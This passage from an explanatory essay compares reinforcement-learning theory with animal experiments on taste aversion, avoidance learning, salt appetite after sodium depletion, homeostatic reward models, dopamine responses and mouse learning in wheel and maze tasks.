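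RL theorists responded by combining two learners. In a model that Lesaint and colleagues published in 2014, one learner predicts what will happen next, and the other stores a value for each object, such as the lever or the food cup. Rats weight the two differently, and those that rely more on the stored values become sign-trackers. The model also implied that longer waits between trials should increase sign-tracking, because a rat that checks the cup during the wait finds it empty, which lowers the cup's stored value and makes the lever relatively more attractive. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found that longer waits did increase sign-tracking, along with dopamine release at the lever. With shorter waits the rats mostly goal-tracked, yet their dopamine now showed the classic pattern, with a response to the lever and none to the expected food. The classic pattern is therefore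 not a reliable mark of sign-tracking, and whether a rat shows it depends on the schedule as well as the rat.

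## What rats readily learn about sickness, pain and escape

Most learning theorists still believed that any response could be attached to any stimulus when the Brelands denied it. Gregory Kimble had written in 1956, in a passage quoted in a Macmillan textbook, that almost anything an animal can do could be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive. Some of the strongest evidence against this view came from a radiation researcher's work with rats, the standard laboratory animal.

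In the 1950s John Garcia noticed that rats drank less while he exposed them to low doses of radiation. They avoided the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber but not the glass bottles in their home cages. He suspected the plastic gave the water a taste. When he and his colleagues sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank much less of it.

In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink saccharin-flavoured water from a spout. Each lick also set off a light and a noise, so the rats met all the cues together and through the same action. Some rats then received lithium or radiation, which made them sick, and others received a shock to the feet. After several trials, the researchers tested the taste and the light and noise separately. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, reviews the results, which formed a crossover:

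| Cue | Followed by sickness | Followed by shock |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Strong aversion | Weak aversion |
| Light and noise | Weak aversion | Strong aversion |

The rats had met both cues before the outcome equally often. In the full Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate is one number for how noticeable the cue is multiplied by another for the outcome. Suppose the cue number is 0.4 for the taste and 0.1 for the light and noise. Because the two cues share one prediction error, the taste then gains four times as much associative strength as the light and noise on every trial, which could describe the sick rats. But the outcome number multiplies both gains equally, so the taste should also gain four times as much when a shock follows. No choice of these numbers can make the taste gain more with sickness and the light and noise gain more with shock. The rule can reproduce this crossover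 only if each pairing of cue and outcome has its own learning rate.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets, using pellet size in place of the light and noise, and found the same crossover.

### Control groups and newborn rats

Neither experiment had a control group. Sickness might make a rat wary of any new taste, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, even if the rat hadn't learned to associate them. Miller and Domjan showed in 1981 that both effects exist, though they soon wear off. Rats avoided a new light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They avoided a new taste 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not six hours later.

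Miller and Domjan then removed these effects from the comparison. They gave each rat a single training trial, in which licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by lithium, shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and vice versa, so both groups had experienced both outcomes and differed only in which one had been paired with the cue. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had been paired with sickness or a light that had been paired with shock. They showed no sign of learning from the other two pairings.

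An adult rat might have learned from its earlier meals that stomach trouble follows tastes and not noises. To test this, Gemberling and Domjan used one-day-old pups. A rat's eyes and ears are closed at that age, so they replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard. The pups learned to avoid saccharin after lithium and cardboard after shock, but not the other way round. Experience before birth could explain this, but an innate bias seems much more likely. Most of the well-controlled evidence comes from Domjan's laboratory, and he counted fewer than a dozen studies with the full design.

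### Sickness that comes hours later

Garcia and Koelling, with Frank Ervin, also reported in 1966 that rats can learn to avoid a taste when sickness follows only after a long delay. In 1967, Smith and Roll tested how long that delay could be. According to *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, they gave rats a new saccharin solution and exposed different groups to X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later. The rats learned to avoid saccharin with delays of up to 12 hours. The effect does not require radiation or drugs. In *Learned taste aversions in rats*, Green and Rachlin made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats learned with delays of up to nine hours. Domjan notes that researchers have not found learning over delays of four to six hours in other situations.

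Temporal-difference learning has difficulty with such delays, although the rats needed only one trial. In the simplest version of the algorithm, a prediction moves back by one step per trial. If each step lasts one second and sickness counts as a reward of −1, the value of a taste 30 minutes before the sickness would not change until trial 1,800.

Many versions solve this with an eligibility trace, a fading record of each recent cue. When an error occurs, each cue's value changes by the learning rate times the error times what is left of the cue's trace. If the trace halves every minute, about a billionth of it remains after 30 minutes. Discounting causes a similar problem, even after long training. With the discount factor of 0.99 per second from the raccoon example, sickness 30 minutes away counts for 0.99^1800 of its full amount, or about 14 billionths.

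If the traces decayed more slowly, the learner would credit the wrong events. With traces that halved every six hours, a taste from six hours before the sickness would keep half of its trace, but a noise from five minutes before would keep 99%, as would everything else the rat had just seen, heard or smelled. Revusky proposed in 1977 that selective association removes this competition, because rats do not readily connect the intervening sights and sounds with sickness. The results from newborn pups suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. The pups selectively associated taste with sickness when the lithium came immediately, but learned nothing when it came 30 or 90 minutes later.

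### How a mouse's brain links a flavour to sickness

Sickness might instead reactivate the brain's record of a recent flavour. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, found evidence of this in mice. They gave the mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which some had never tasted and others had drunk on four earlier days. Thirty minutes later, they injected the mice with lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, the first group strongly avoided the flavour, while the second still preferred it to water.

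The researchers also recorded from neurons in the central amygdala, a region that receives signals of malaise from the hindbrain. A new flavour activated 34% of these neurons, compared with 11% for water and, in a separate experiment, 17% for a familiar flavour. Almost all of them became less active when the mice stopped drinking, so they did not link the flavour to later malaise by firing continuously. Half an hour later, the researchers used light to activate the hindbrain neurons that signal malaise. The amygdala neurons that had responded to the new flavour fired again, while those that had responded to water changed little. Lithium had the same effect, but not in mice whose malaise neurons the researchers had destroyed, and those mice also learned less well.

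When the mice tasted the flavour again, the flavour neurons that sickness had reactivated most strongly responded more than they had the first time. If reactivation causes the learning, the brain does not need to pass a prediction back through 1,800 seconds, because the flavour and sickness signals occur together.

Something must still mark the right neurons during the delay. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, raised the activity of an enzyme in the amygdala for tens of seconds. They suggest that this starts longer-lasting chemical changes that act as an eligibility trace, but they did not demonstrate these changes over the half hour. They also did not block the reactivation while leaving the malaise signal intact, which would test more directly whether the reactivation causes learning. The malaise neurons may do more than signal sickness. *Ingestion-activated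 CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that they also fire during eating, and that mice need this activity to learn about tastes.

### Running from shock and pressing a lever

Rats also learn some responses to danger much more readily than others. In a typical avoidance experiment, a warning signal comes before a shock, and the rat can prevent the shock by making a particular response in time. According to *Avoidance, classical, and pseudoconditioning as a function of species-specific defense reactions* (Bond, 1984), a rat may learn to jump out of a box after one or two shocks, yet fail to learn to press a lever after several thousand trials. Both responses prevent the same shock, so the difference must lie in the response or in how it fits the situation.

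Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that frightened animals are largely limited to innate species-specific defence reactions, which in rats include fleeing, freezing and fighting. Rats quickly learn to avoid shock if the required response is one of these. Bolles first thought that shock punished the other responses until only the right one remained. Because punishment seemed to increase freezing, he later proposed instead that a rat flees if it can see a way out and otherwise freezes.

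The older theory held that an avoidance response is rewarding because it turns off a frightening signal. Crawford, Masterson and Wilson (1977) tested this in *Species-specific defense reactions in escape-from-fear situations*. They first paired a signal with shock, then stopped the shocks and let rats jump a hurdle to turn the signal off. In four experiments the rats did not learn to jump. In a fifth, the researchers punished some rats for staying still on one early trial, and these rats did better, which suggests that freezing had interfered with jumping.

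Bond compared a line of rats bred to be good at avoiding shock by crossing between two compartments with a line bred to be poor at it. A tone sounded for up to five seconds before each shock. For some rats, crossing during the tone prevented the shock. For others, crossing brought the shock immediately, while staying put only delayed it until the tone ended. Over 50 trials, rats in both conditions crossed increasingly often, though somewhat more when crossing prevented the shock. The good avoiders learned faster in both conditions. When the tone and shock were unrelated, crossing did not increase and the lines did not differ. The good avoiders did badly on another task in which they had to hold back to avoid shock, and the poor avoiders did well on it. The two lines therefore seem to differ in whether they tend to flee or freeze, rather than in how well they learn in general.

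Like the pigeons whose pecks cancelled their food, some of Bond's rats kept making an innate response that did not help them. *Safety out of control* (2016), which relates such conflicts to RL, mentions squirrel monkeys that reacted to shock by pulling at their restraints and apparently could not stop, even though pulling brought more shocks.

Learning still matters in these cases. Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, argues that animals cannot safely try out defences against a predator, but can use fast Pavlovian learning to decide when to use the ones they have. A rat that receives a shock in a box freezes afterwards if it had time to take in the box first, but not if the shock came the moment it entered. The rat freezes because it has learned that the box is dangerous, although it did not have to learn how to freeze.

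Bolles's contrast between easy and difficult responses also depends on the procedure. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020) report in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats* that about a quarter of rats freeze and avoid shock poorly under standard protocols, but all their rats learned to avoid it when the warning lasted longer. Rats can learn to press a lever to end or prevent a shock. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement* (2026), rats that also pressed levers for food and company spent up to 14 sessions learning to end a shock by pressing a lever. After up to ten more sessions in which pressing early could prevent the shock, they missed few trials and prevented the shock about as often as they ended it after it had started.

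### Preparedness

Martin Seligman ate a steak with sauce béarnaise in 1966 and began vomiting about six hours later. Seligman (1980) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the sauce still tasted foul to him after 13 years, although the steak did not. The aversion persisted even though he knew that stomach flu was going around and that the sauce was not to blame. The sauce had been one of his favourite foods, so familiarity does not always prevent an aversion the way it did in the mice.

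Seligman proposed in 1970 that evolution has prepared animals to learn some associations, left them unprepared for others, and made them contraprepared for those they learn with great difficulty or not at all. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains that an association's place on this scale depends on how much training an animal needs to learn it. But preparedness can't explain why rats quickly associate taste with sickness if their quick learning is the only evidence that they are prepared.

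The idea is more useful if other evidence supports it. Fanselow describes Susan Mineka's experiments with laboratory-born monkeys, which did not fear snakes at first but learned to after watching another monkey react to one. A video worked as well as a live demonstration. When Mineka edited the video so that the monkey seemed afraid of a flower, the viewers learned little. Because snakes, unlike flowers, can kill monkeys, an evolutionary account could have predicted which fear would be easier to learn. Anatomy can also provide evidence. Rats associate shock with tones more readily than with lights, partly because hearing and vision connect differently to the amygdala.

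Seligman considered his paper a failure, despite its many citations. He had hoped researchers would compare what different species learn easily and relate the differences to how each species lives, but most looked for similarities instead. Studying the differences would also have helped to answer the charge of circularity.

### Building expectations into the learner

An RL theorist can reply that a learner need not start out neutral. It can begin with innate expectations about what causes what and revise them through experience. For example, suppose that a rat starts with a 20% expectation that a new taste is harmful and a 0.1% expectation that a light is. Harmful things are followed by sickness half of the time, and harmless things 5% of the time. If the rat becomes sick after a new taste, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability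 that the taste is harmful:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

The same calculation gives only 1% for the light. If the rat has already had the taste four times without getting sick, its expectation of harm has fallen to about 2%, and one bout of sickness raises it to only 16%. This resembles the behavior of the mice that kept drinking familiar Kool-Aid.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that even an ideal learner can learn different amounts from equal pairings. In Garcia and Koelling's training, the taste always came with the light and noise, so the trials gave no information about which was responsible, and an ideal learner would have had to rely on what it already expected. Zimmerman and colleagues likewise include the way malaise reactivates recent flavours among the brain's "built-in priors".

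On this view, we cannot predict what an animal will learn without knowing its initial expectations. We need evidence of those expectations from outside the experiment, or the explanation is as circular as preparedness. The learner must also register what kind of harm occurred, because if sickness and shock both counted only as a reward of −1, it could not link sickness to the taste and shock to the light.

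A model of avoidance must also give the learner a starting policy for danger, because expecting a shock after a tone does not by itself make a rat run or freeze. This policy competes with what the learner finds out about its own actions, much as the urge to peck does in the pigeon model.

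## Salt-deprived rats that wanted what they had learned to avoid

An animal's needs can change how it responds to a cue before it has any new experience of what the cue predicts. The clearest demonstration comes from rats and salt. Very salty water is normally unpleasant, but an animal short of sodium likes it, much as food tastes better to a hungry person. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* uses the term alliesthesia for this effect of need on pleasure. Wild animals often run short of sodium, but laboratory rats almost never do, so experimenters can create a need the rats have not felt before.

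Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the cage walls. One lever appeared with a sound, and then a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, entered the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. Another lever, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The training was purely Pavlovian. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

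After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic, which triggered the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 cm of it. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them chew any lever they saw. Over 80% of the rats also made the licking movements that rats normally make when they like a taste.

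The rats did not taste the strong salt solution again until after this test, when they showed 40 times as many signs of liking it as on any earlier day. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, their aversion to the lever partly returned, although they had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime. But they had drunk weaker salt water while recovering, so this second reversal is less clean evidence than the first.

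The group was small, at twelve rats, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them. It did not depend on whether a rat had been a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker in an earlier test with food. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive, but that would not explain why they went to the salt lever rather than the third one.

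### Why a stored value fails

Model-free RL cannot produce this reversal. Suppose the salt counts as a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's stored value is about −0.995. The injections do not change that value, so a model-free rat should avoid the lever the next day as it did before. Because no salt arrives during the test, each appearance of the lever moves the value a tenth of the way towards zero but never makes it positive. Even if the salt did arrive and now counted as +1, the rat would have to taste it seven times before the value rose above zero.

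Storing a separate value for each bodily state does not explain their behavior, because the rats had never seen the lever while short of sodium. The lever's value in that state would be zero or carried over from the normal state, and neither value would draw a rat to it.

### Is it reinforcement learning?

Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain for clues to controlling future AI, argued in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong that the rats were not doing RL. In RL, he wrote, a rat would have to nibble the lever by chance while short of salt, find that rewarding, and then do it more. These rats had no such experience. They were not imitating other rats, because they had not seen any do it, and they were not following a fixed reflex, because the link between the lever and salt was arbitrary. Byrnes hoped that AI designers could learn from how evolution had given rats a goal before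 they met the situation it was for.

Commenters replied that many model-based algorithms could do what the rats did. Such an algorithm would predict from the lever that salt was coming, then use its reward function, which assigns a reward to each outcome, to evaluate salt given the rat's current state. Byrnes then narrowed the claim to RL that learns about reward only from rewards it has already received. The narrower claim still covers some model-based systems, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns to predict rewards from those it has observed. It does not cover MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, which has the rules of the game and can work out whether any imagined position is a win.

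The narrower claim is right, and so is the reply. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain what a suitable model would need. It must predict what the outcome is, a salty taste, and not just that it is bad. It must also take account of the body's present state and give the value of the taste in that state. In symbols, for a cue followed immediately by one of several outcomes:

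V(cue, state) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | cue) × r(outcome, state)

Training could teach the rats that salt almost always followed the lever and that salt was unpleasant when their sodium levels were normal, but not that it would be rewarding when they were short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures with a value at each leaf, and a tree built from these rats' experience had no leaf for "nice saltiness". Even with a perfect model of the cage, a rat that had learned its reward function from experience alone would still avoid the lever when short of sodium.

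The missing value is probably innate, since a severe lack of sodium can kill an animal before it learns by trial and error. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) also considers that the rats may at times have been slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty feed, and generalised from that to the strong solution. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

Byrnes doubted that a brain could evaluate something that has not happened yet by running its whole innate reward system on the imagined event, because that system includes pain receptors, hormones and many brain regions. He withdrew the 2020 post because of its mistakes, but the 2024 article keeps a version of its solution. In this account, one part of the brain learns to predict that salt is about to arrive. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive this prediction and respond to it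 according to the body's current state, so they do not have to evaluate every possible plan.

Pavlov's even simpler idea, stimulus substitution, is that a cue activates some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome and so takes on some of its appeal. Dayan and Berridge suggest that this may also partly explain why the Brelands' pigs rooted at coins as if they were food. But the animal does not mistake the cue for the outcome. When the arrival of another rat signalled food, hungry rats approached and groomed the newcomer but did not try to eat it.

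Rats can still change their response to salt cues when they become short of sodium, even after their neocortex has been surgically removed, so an elaborate plan made in the cortex is an unlikely explanation. RL can therefore account for the salt result, but only if the animal predicts the specific outcome and has a reward function that already covers a state it has never been in. RL does not explain where that reward function comes from.

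### A factor for wanting

Berridge and colleagues' theory predicted the reversal. They distinguish liking, the pleasure an outcome gives, from wanting, the pull that the outcome or its cue exerts. They call this pull incentive salience. In their theory, wanting depends on both what the animal has learned and the state of its brain and body when it meets the cue.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this into an equation by adding a factor κ (kappa) to the temporal-difference model. It equals 1 when the animal's state is the same as in training, rises above 1 with a relevant need and falls below 1 when the animal has had enough. There are two versions:

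wanting = κ × r + γV(next)

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

The first version can change how good or bad a cue is, but it cannot turn a bad cue into a good one. If the lever has a learned reward of −1.3 and nothing follows the salt, a κ of 5 gives −6.5, so the rat should avoid the lever even more. The second version adds the natural logarithm of κ, giving −1.3 + 1.61, or about +0.3, which makes the lever attractive. With a weaker need and a κ of 2, the value would be −0.6, so the rat would still avoid the lever. A negative multiplier would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of several salt solutions the best.

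They also tested the theory without salt. They presented two cues, one after the other, before sugar and recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. A pure prediction-error signal should be largest at the first cue, but wanting should be greatest at the second, just before the sugar. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, mainly strengthened the response to the second cue, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted.

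κ mostly describes the result of the salt experiment, though, rather than explaining it. Nobody measured κ separately, and the modeller picks the version of the equation that suits the case. The brain must also apply the right κ to each cue, which requires information about which lever means salt and which means sugar. A model-free value does not contain that information. Dayan and Berridge accept this criticism, although Berridge co-wrote the original model. They conclude that the calculation must be model-based and that nobody had yet proposed a full algorithm for it.

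### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead. Homeostasis is the regulation of variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each variable has a set point, h\*, and a current level, h. The animal's drive, D, grows with the distance between them:

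D(H) = (sum over all variables of |h\* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for all the current levels together, and n and m determine how steeply drive rises with need. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall or excess. An animal that is 10 units short of water has a drive of 100. If it drinks 4 units, it is 6 short and its drive falls to 36, so the reward is 64. An animal only 4 units short gets a reward of 16 from the same drink. An animal 1 unit short ends up with 3 units too many, which raises its drive from 1 to 9, so the reward is −8.

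An animal's other needs also affect the reward. If the animal that is 10 units short of water is also 10 units short of food, the same drink reduces its drive from about 141 to 106, so the reward is 35 instead of 64. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need weakens the pursuit of another, such as hunger reducing sexual behaviour.

They also prove that, if an animal discounts the future, maximising its reward is the same as minimising its total discounted drive. Without discounting, its total reward would depend only on the first and last levels of drive. For example, the thirsty animal could drink 4 units now and 6 later, for rewards of 64 and 36. Or it could become 2 units thirstier and then drink 12, for rewards of −44 and 144. Both add up to 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 96.4 and 85.6, so drinking at once is better.

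The same equation can reverse the value of salt. Suppose that each squirt adds 3 units of sodium. For a rat at its set point, the reward is 0 − 9 = −9. For a rat that is 5 units short, it is 25 − 4 = +21. But a homeostatic reward does not by itself explain what the rats did, because a model-free learner would still have −9 stored for the lever. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that learning whether an action is rewarding in a given bodily state requires experience of that state. Their model-based version avoids the problem by learning that the lever predicts salt, estimating from the taste how much sodium the salt would supply, and calculating the reward from the current shortage. The rule for drive is built in, so the model can value salt in a state of shortage that the rat has never experienced.

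The estimate from taste also explains why thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water learned to peck a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it sent the same amount straight to the stomach. In the model, the animal does not sense the water in its stomach as an outcome of pecking, so the key gains no value. The water still reduces its thirst, and in the experiments the animals stopped working once they had received enough water by either route.

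Homeostatic RL also explains how animals prepare for a need that has not yet arisen. Alcohol lowers body temperature. If a cue regularly comes before an injection of alcohol, animals learn to warm themselves when the cue appears, and on the first day without alcohol their temperature rises above normal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the κ model cannot account for this, because the animal's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so it has no need that would increase its motivation.

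The theory avoids circular explanations by defining reward through measurable bodily needs, but parts of it are flexible. To explain why animals overeat sugary and fatty food, for example, Keramati and Gutkin add a reward that does not depend on need. A later paper, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applies the theory directly to salt. It adds a drive function to a standard RL agent to model how salty tastes and sodium need combine.

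### When animals must taste before they act

Instrumental actions often do not adjust so readily. Researchers study this with outcome devaluation, in which they train an animal to work for an outcome and then make that outcome less valuable, for instance by feeding the animal until it is full. They then test whether the animal still works when nothing is delivered. An animal that stops at once must have used some knowledge of the outcome. After very long training, animals often keep working, which researchers usually attribute to model-free habit. Dayan and Berridge point out that these animals might instead have come to expect something vague, like "tasty food", which stays valuable when one particular food is devalued.

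Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine changed the animal's need instead. As Byrnes describes it, they trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Before training, other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, without having to work for them. These rats strongly preferred the lever in the test. They had apparently learned from experience that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

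The rats' earlier experience may also matter. Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that rats adjusted at once if the sugar water was more dilute. Dickinson and Balleine later confirmed this and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

The salt rats may not have needed such experience because their outcome was closer in time. The salt came as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, while the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to the drink and push open a flap. Balleine had found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever for food but did not open the flap to get it. Byrnes proposes that specific predictions, such as imminent salt or food, fade quickly with delay and distraction, while a general sense that an action is worthwhile extends further back from the outcome.

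Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and vomited. The next morning he set out to buy more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan offered a different explanation in 2005. The rat's model may predict the new value correctly but with great uncertainty, because the state is unfamiliar. The habit system is insensitive to the change, so its prediction seems more certain and controls the action. Tasting the outcome removes the uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge add that Pavlovian predictions may be less uncertain because they do not depend on whether an action will work. But they also report that incentive learning proceeds normally when a drug blocks dopamine, while dopamine strongly affects the pull of a cue, which suggests two different mechanisms.

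An experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas reported in 1983 shows how easily the two can look alike. In Byrnes's simplified account, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind the other. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the others, this was reversed. When the researchers made all the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Rats pressed more when they needed sodium more and when they had met salt water there more often, but whether pressing had produced the salt water made no difference. The cage had apparently become a cue for salt and made the rats generally more active. An experimenter who tested only the first group might have concluded that they were pressing the lever to get salt.

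### Hunger, thirst and dopamine

Need also changes the dopamine signal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that, in rats with normal sodium levels, dopamine neurons were less active than usual when the rats tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste made their activity peak even higher than it had for sugar. Robinson and Berridge had studied the response to the cue alone in 21 other rats by measuring a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons showed a clear increase when sodium-deficient rats saw the salt lever, but not when they were deficient and did not see it. The groups were small, and the method does not measure how much dopamine the neurons released.

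In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) compared food and water cues in the same mice. One tone signaled that a mouse could get a food pellet by poking its nose into one port within five seconds, and another tone signaled water at a second port. After a night without food, 11 mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials but 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 70% of water trials and 28% of food trials.

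Dopamine activity followed the same pattern. In thirsty mice, the average response to the water tone was nearly twice as large as the response to the food tone, and in hungry mice the food tone produced the larger response. Most of the recorded neurons responded to both tones (72% in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty ones). The same neurons therefore seem to respond more strongly to whichever cue matches the need, rather than dividing into a food group and a water group.

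The researchers also used a drug to switch on hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice. Dopamine neurons then responded to the food tone even more strongly than in real hunger, while their response to the water tone did not change significantly. Because most dopamine neurons respond to both cues, a general increase in their excitability would have strengthened both responses. Mamaligas and colleagues conclude that hunger probably acts on signals before they reach the dopamine neurons, or on the fibres that deliver them.

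These results partly answer the worry of Schultz and colleagues that an animal guided by dopamine alone might approach food when it was thirsty. If thirst has already adjusted the dopamine signal, the animal will usually choose the water cue over the food cue. But the results are weaker evidence for a model-based calculation than the salt experiment, because the mice had trained while short of both food and water. A model-free learner that kept separate values for hunger and thirst could have learned from that experience to respond in the same way.

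## Thirsty mice at a steering wheel and in a labyrinth

An RL account of animal learning has to explain why mice learn to get water much faster in some tasks than in others. Two studies from 2021 used thirsty mice of the same inbred strain. In one, the mice took more than 10,000 trials on average to master turning a wheel left or right. In the other, they learned a route through a maze with 64 dead ends after about ten drinks.

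### Turning a wheel for drops of sugar water

The International Brain Laboratory (2021), a collaboration of neuroscientists, describes the wheel task in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*. Its members trained mice in seven laboratories in three countries because they wanted a task that would give the same results everywhere. Each mouse first had surgery to attach a small bar to its skull that would later hold its head still. Staff handled and weighed it every day while it recovered, then restricted its water. At weekends it got either a measured ration of water or free access to water containing citric acid, which saved staff from measuring each mouse's share. The researchers watched for problems such as pain and heavy weight loss, and dropped 4 of the 210 mice before training began.

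For the first three days of training, the wheel was locked. In sessions that grew from about 15 minutes to an hour, the mouse sat with its head fixed in front of a small screen, where a striped patch appeared on the left, on the right or in the centre. When the patch was in the centre, the mouse got 3 microlitres (thousandths of a millilitre) of sugar water, whatever it did. This was Pavlovian conditioning, with the central patch as the cue. On the fourth day the researchers unlocked the wheel and the task became instrumental. The patch now appeared on one side, and the mouse had up to a minute to bring it to the centre by turning the wheel with its front paws. It got a drop of sugar water if it turned the wheel the right way; otherwise it heard a burst of noise and had to wait two seconds.

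The researchers shaped the behaviour by gradually making the task harder. At first the stripes had strong contrast, and a small turn of the wheel moved them a long way. Once a mouse had completed 200 trials in a session, it had to turn the wheel twice as far, and its reward shrank in small steps to 1.5 microlitres, which encouraged it to do more trials. As the mouse's choices improved, the researchers added fainter stripes, and eventually some trials with no stripes at all, on which the mouse had to guess. After a mistake on an easy trial, the program usually repeated the trial, so a mouse that always turned the same way would keep failing.

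A session lasted up to 90 minutes but usually ended sooner if the mouse slowed down. Mice that had learned the task averaged 719 trials per session. A mouse that got 80% of those trials right, earning a 1.5-microlitre drop for each, would receive a little under a millilitre of sugar water.

Of the 206 mice that started training, 140 mastered this basic task. They took an average of 18.4 days, with a range of 3 to 59, and an average of 10,800 trials, with a range of 1,000 to 43,000. Of the other 66 mice, only 14 failed to learn within the 40 days usually allowed. The researchers lost 16 to infection, illness or injury and 17 to practical problems such as broken equipment. Another 12 progressed too slowly or grew too old, and 7 left the study for unrecorded reasons.

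A mouse had mastered the task when, for three sessions in a row, it detected faint patches, showed little preference for either side and made few mistakes on easy trials. Mice took about 7,400 trials on average to reach 80% correct on the easy trials, which is a lot of practice for a choice between left and right. Roughly the last third of their training went into refinements after that point.

Mice in some laboratories learned faster than in others, but once trained they behaved so similarly that a statistical classifier could not identify which laboratory a mouse came from. The mice used the patch to choose, but they also tended to repeat their previous choice, although this did not help them. In a harder version of the task, which 98 mice mastered, recent experience did help, because the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a while and then mostly on the other. The mice began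 to use this pattern in their first sessions with it, so they may have expected the recent past to be informative all along, which is often sensible in nature but was a handicap in the basic task.

### A night in the labyrinth

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave their mice no training. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, they describe an ordinary cage joined by a tube to a dark maze about 60 cm square, with corridors barely 3 cm wide. The corridor from the entrance forked through six levels, giving 63 T-shaped junctions and 64 dead ends. At one dead end, a mouse that poked its nose into a hole got about 30 microlitres of water, and the hole then gave nothing for 90 seconds. The researchers opened the tube in the evening, left the mouse alone and filmed it from below for seven hours in infrared light.

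Ten mice had gone without water for almost a day and could drink only in the maze. Ten others had food and water in their cage and got neither in the maze. One mouse in this second group barely entered the maze, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

All ten thirsty mice found the water within about 33 minutes and in fewer than 17 trips. They probably did not smell it from a distance, since they often turned away in the last corridor and found the hole only by touching it.

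The shortest route from the entrance to the water takes six steps, counting each move from one junction or dead end to the next. The maze has no loops, so a mouse must undo every wrong step with another one:

errors = (steps taken − 6) / 2

A mouse that takes 26 steps has therefore made 10 errors. Some early trips to the water took hundreds of steps. The error rate then fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) over roughly ten rewards. Late in the night, about 75% of trips were perfect, and some took as little as two seconds.

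### Is it a thousand times faster?

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as learning a "10-bit" choice from ten rewards, and put the learning rate at 1,000 times that of tasks like the wheel. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. At each of the six junctions a mouse can take either of two new corridors or go back, so a mouse choosing at random would get all six right 1 time in 3⁶ = 729. The six choices together therefore amount to log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits. The wheel task is a single choice between left and right, so it counts as 1 bit.

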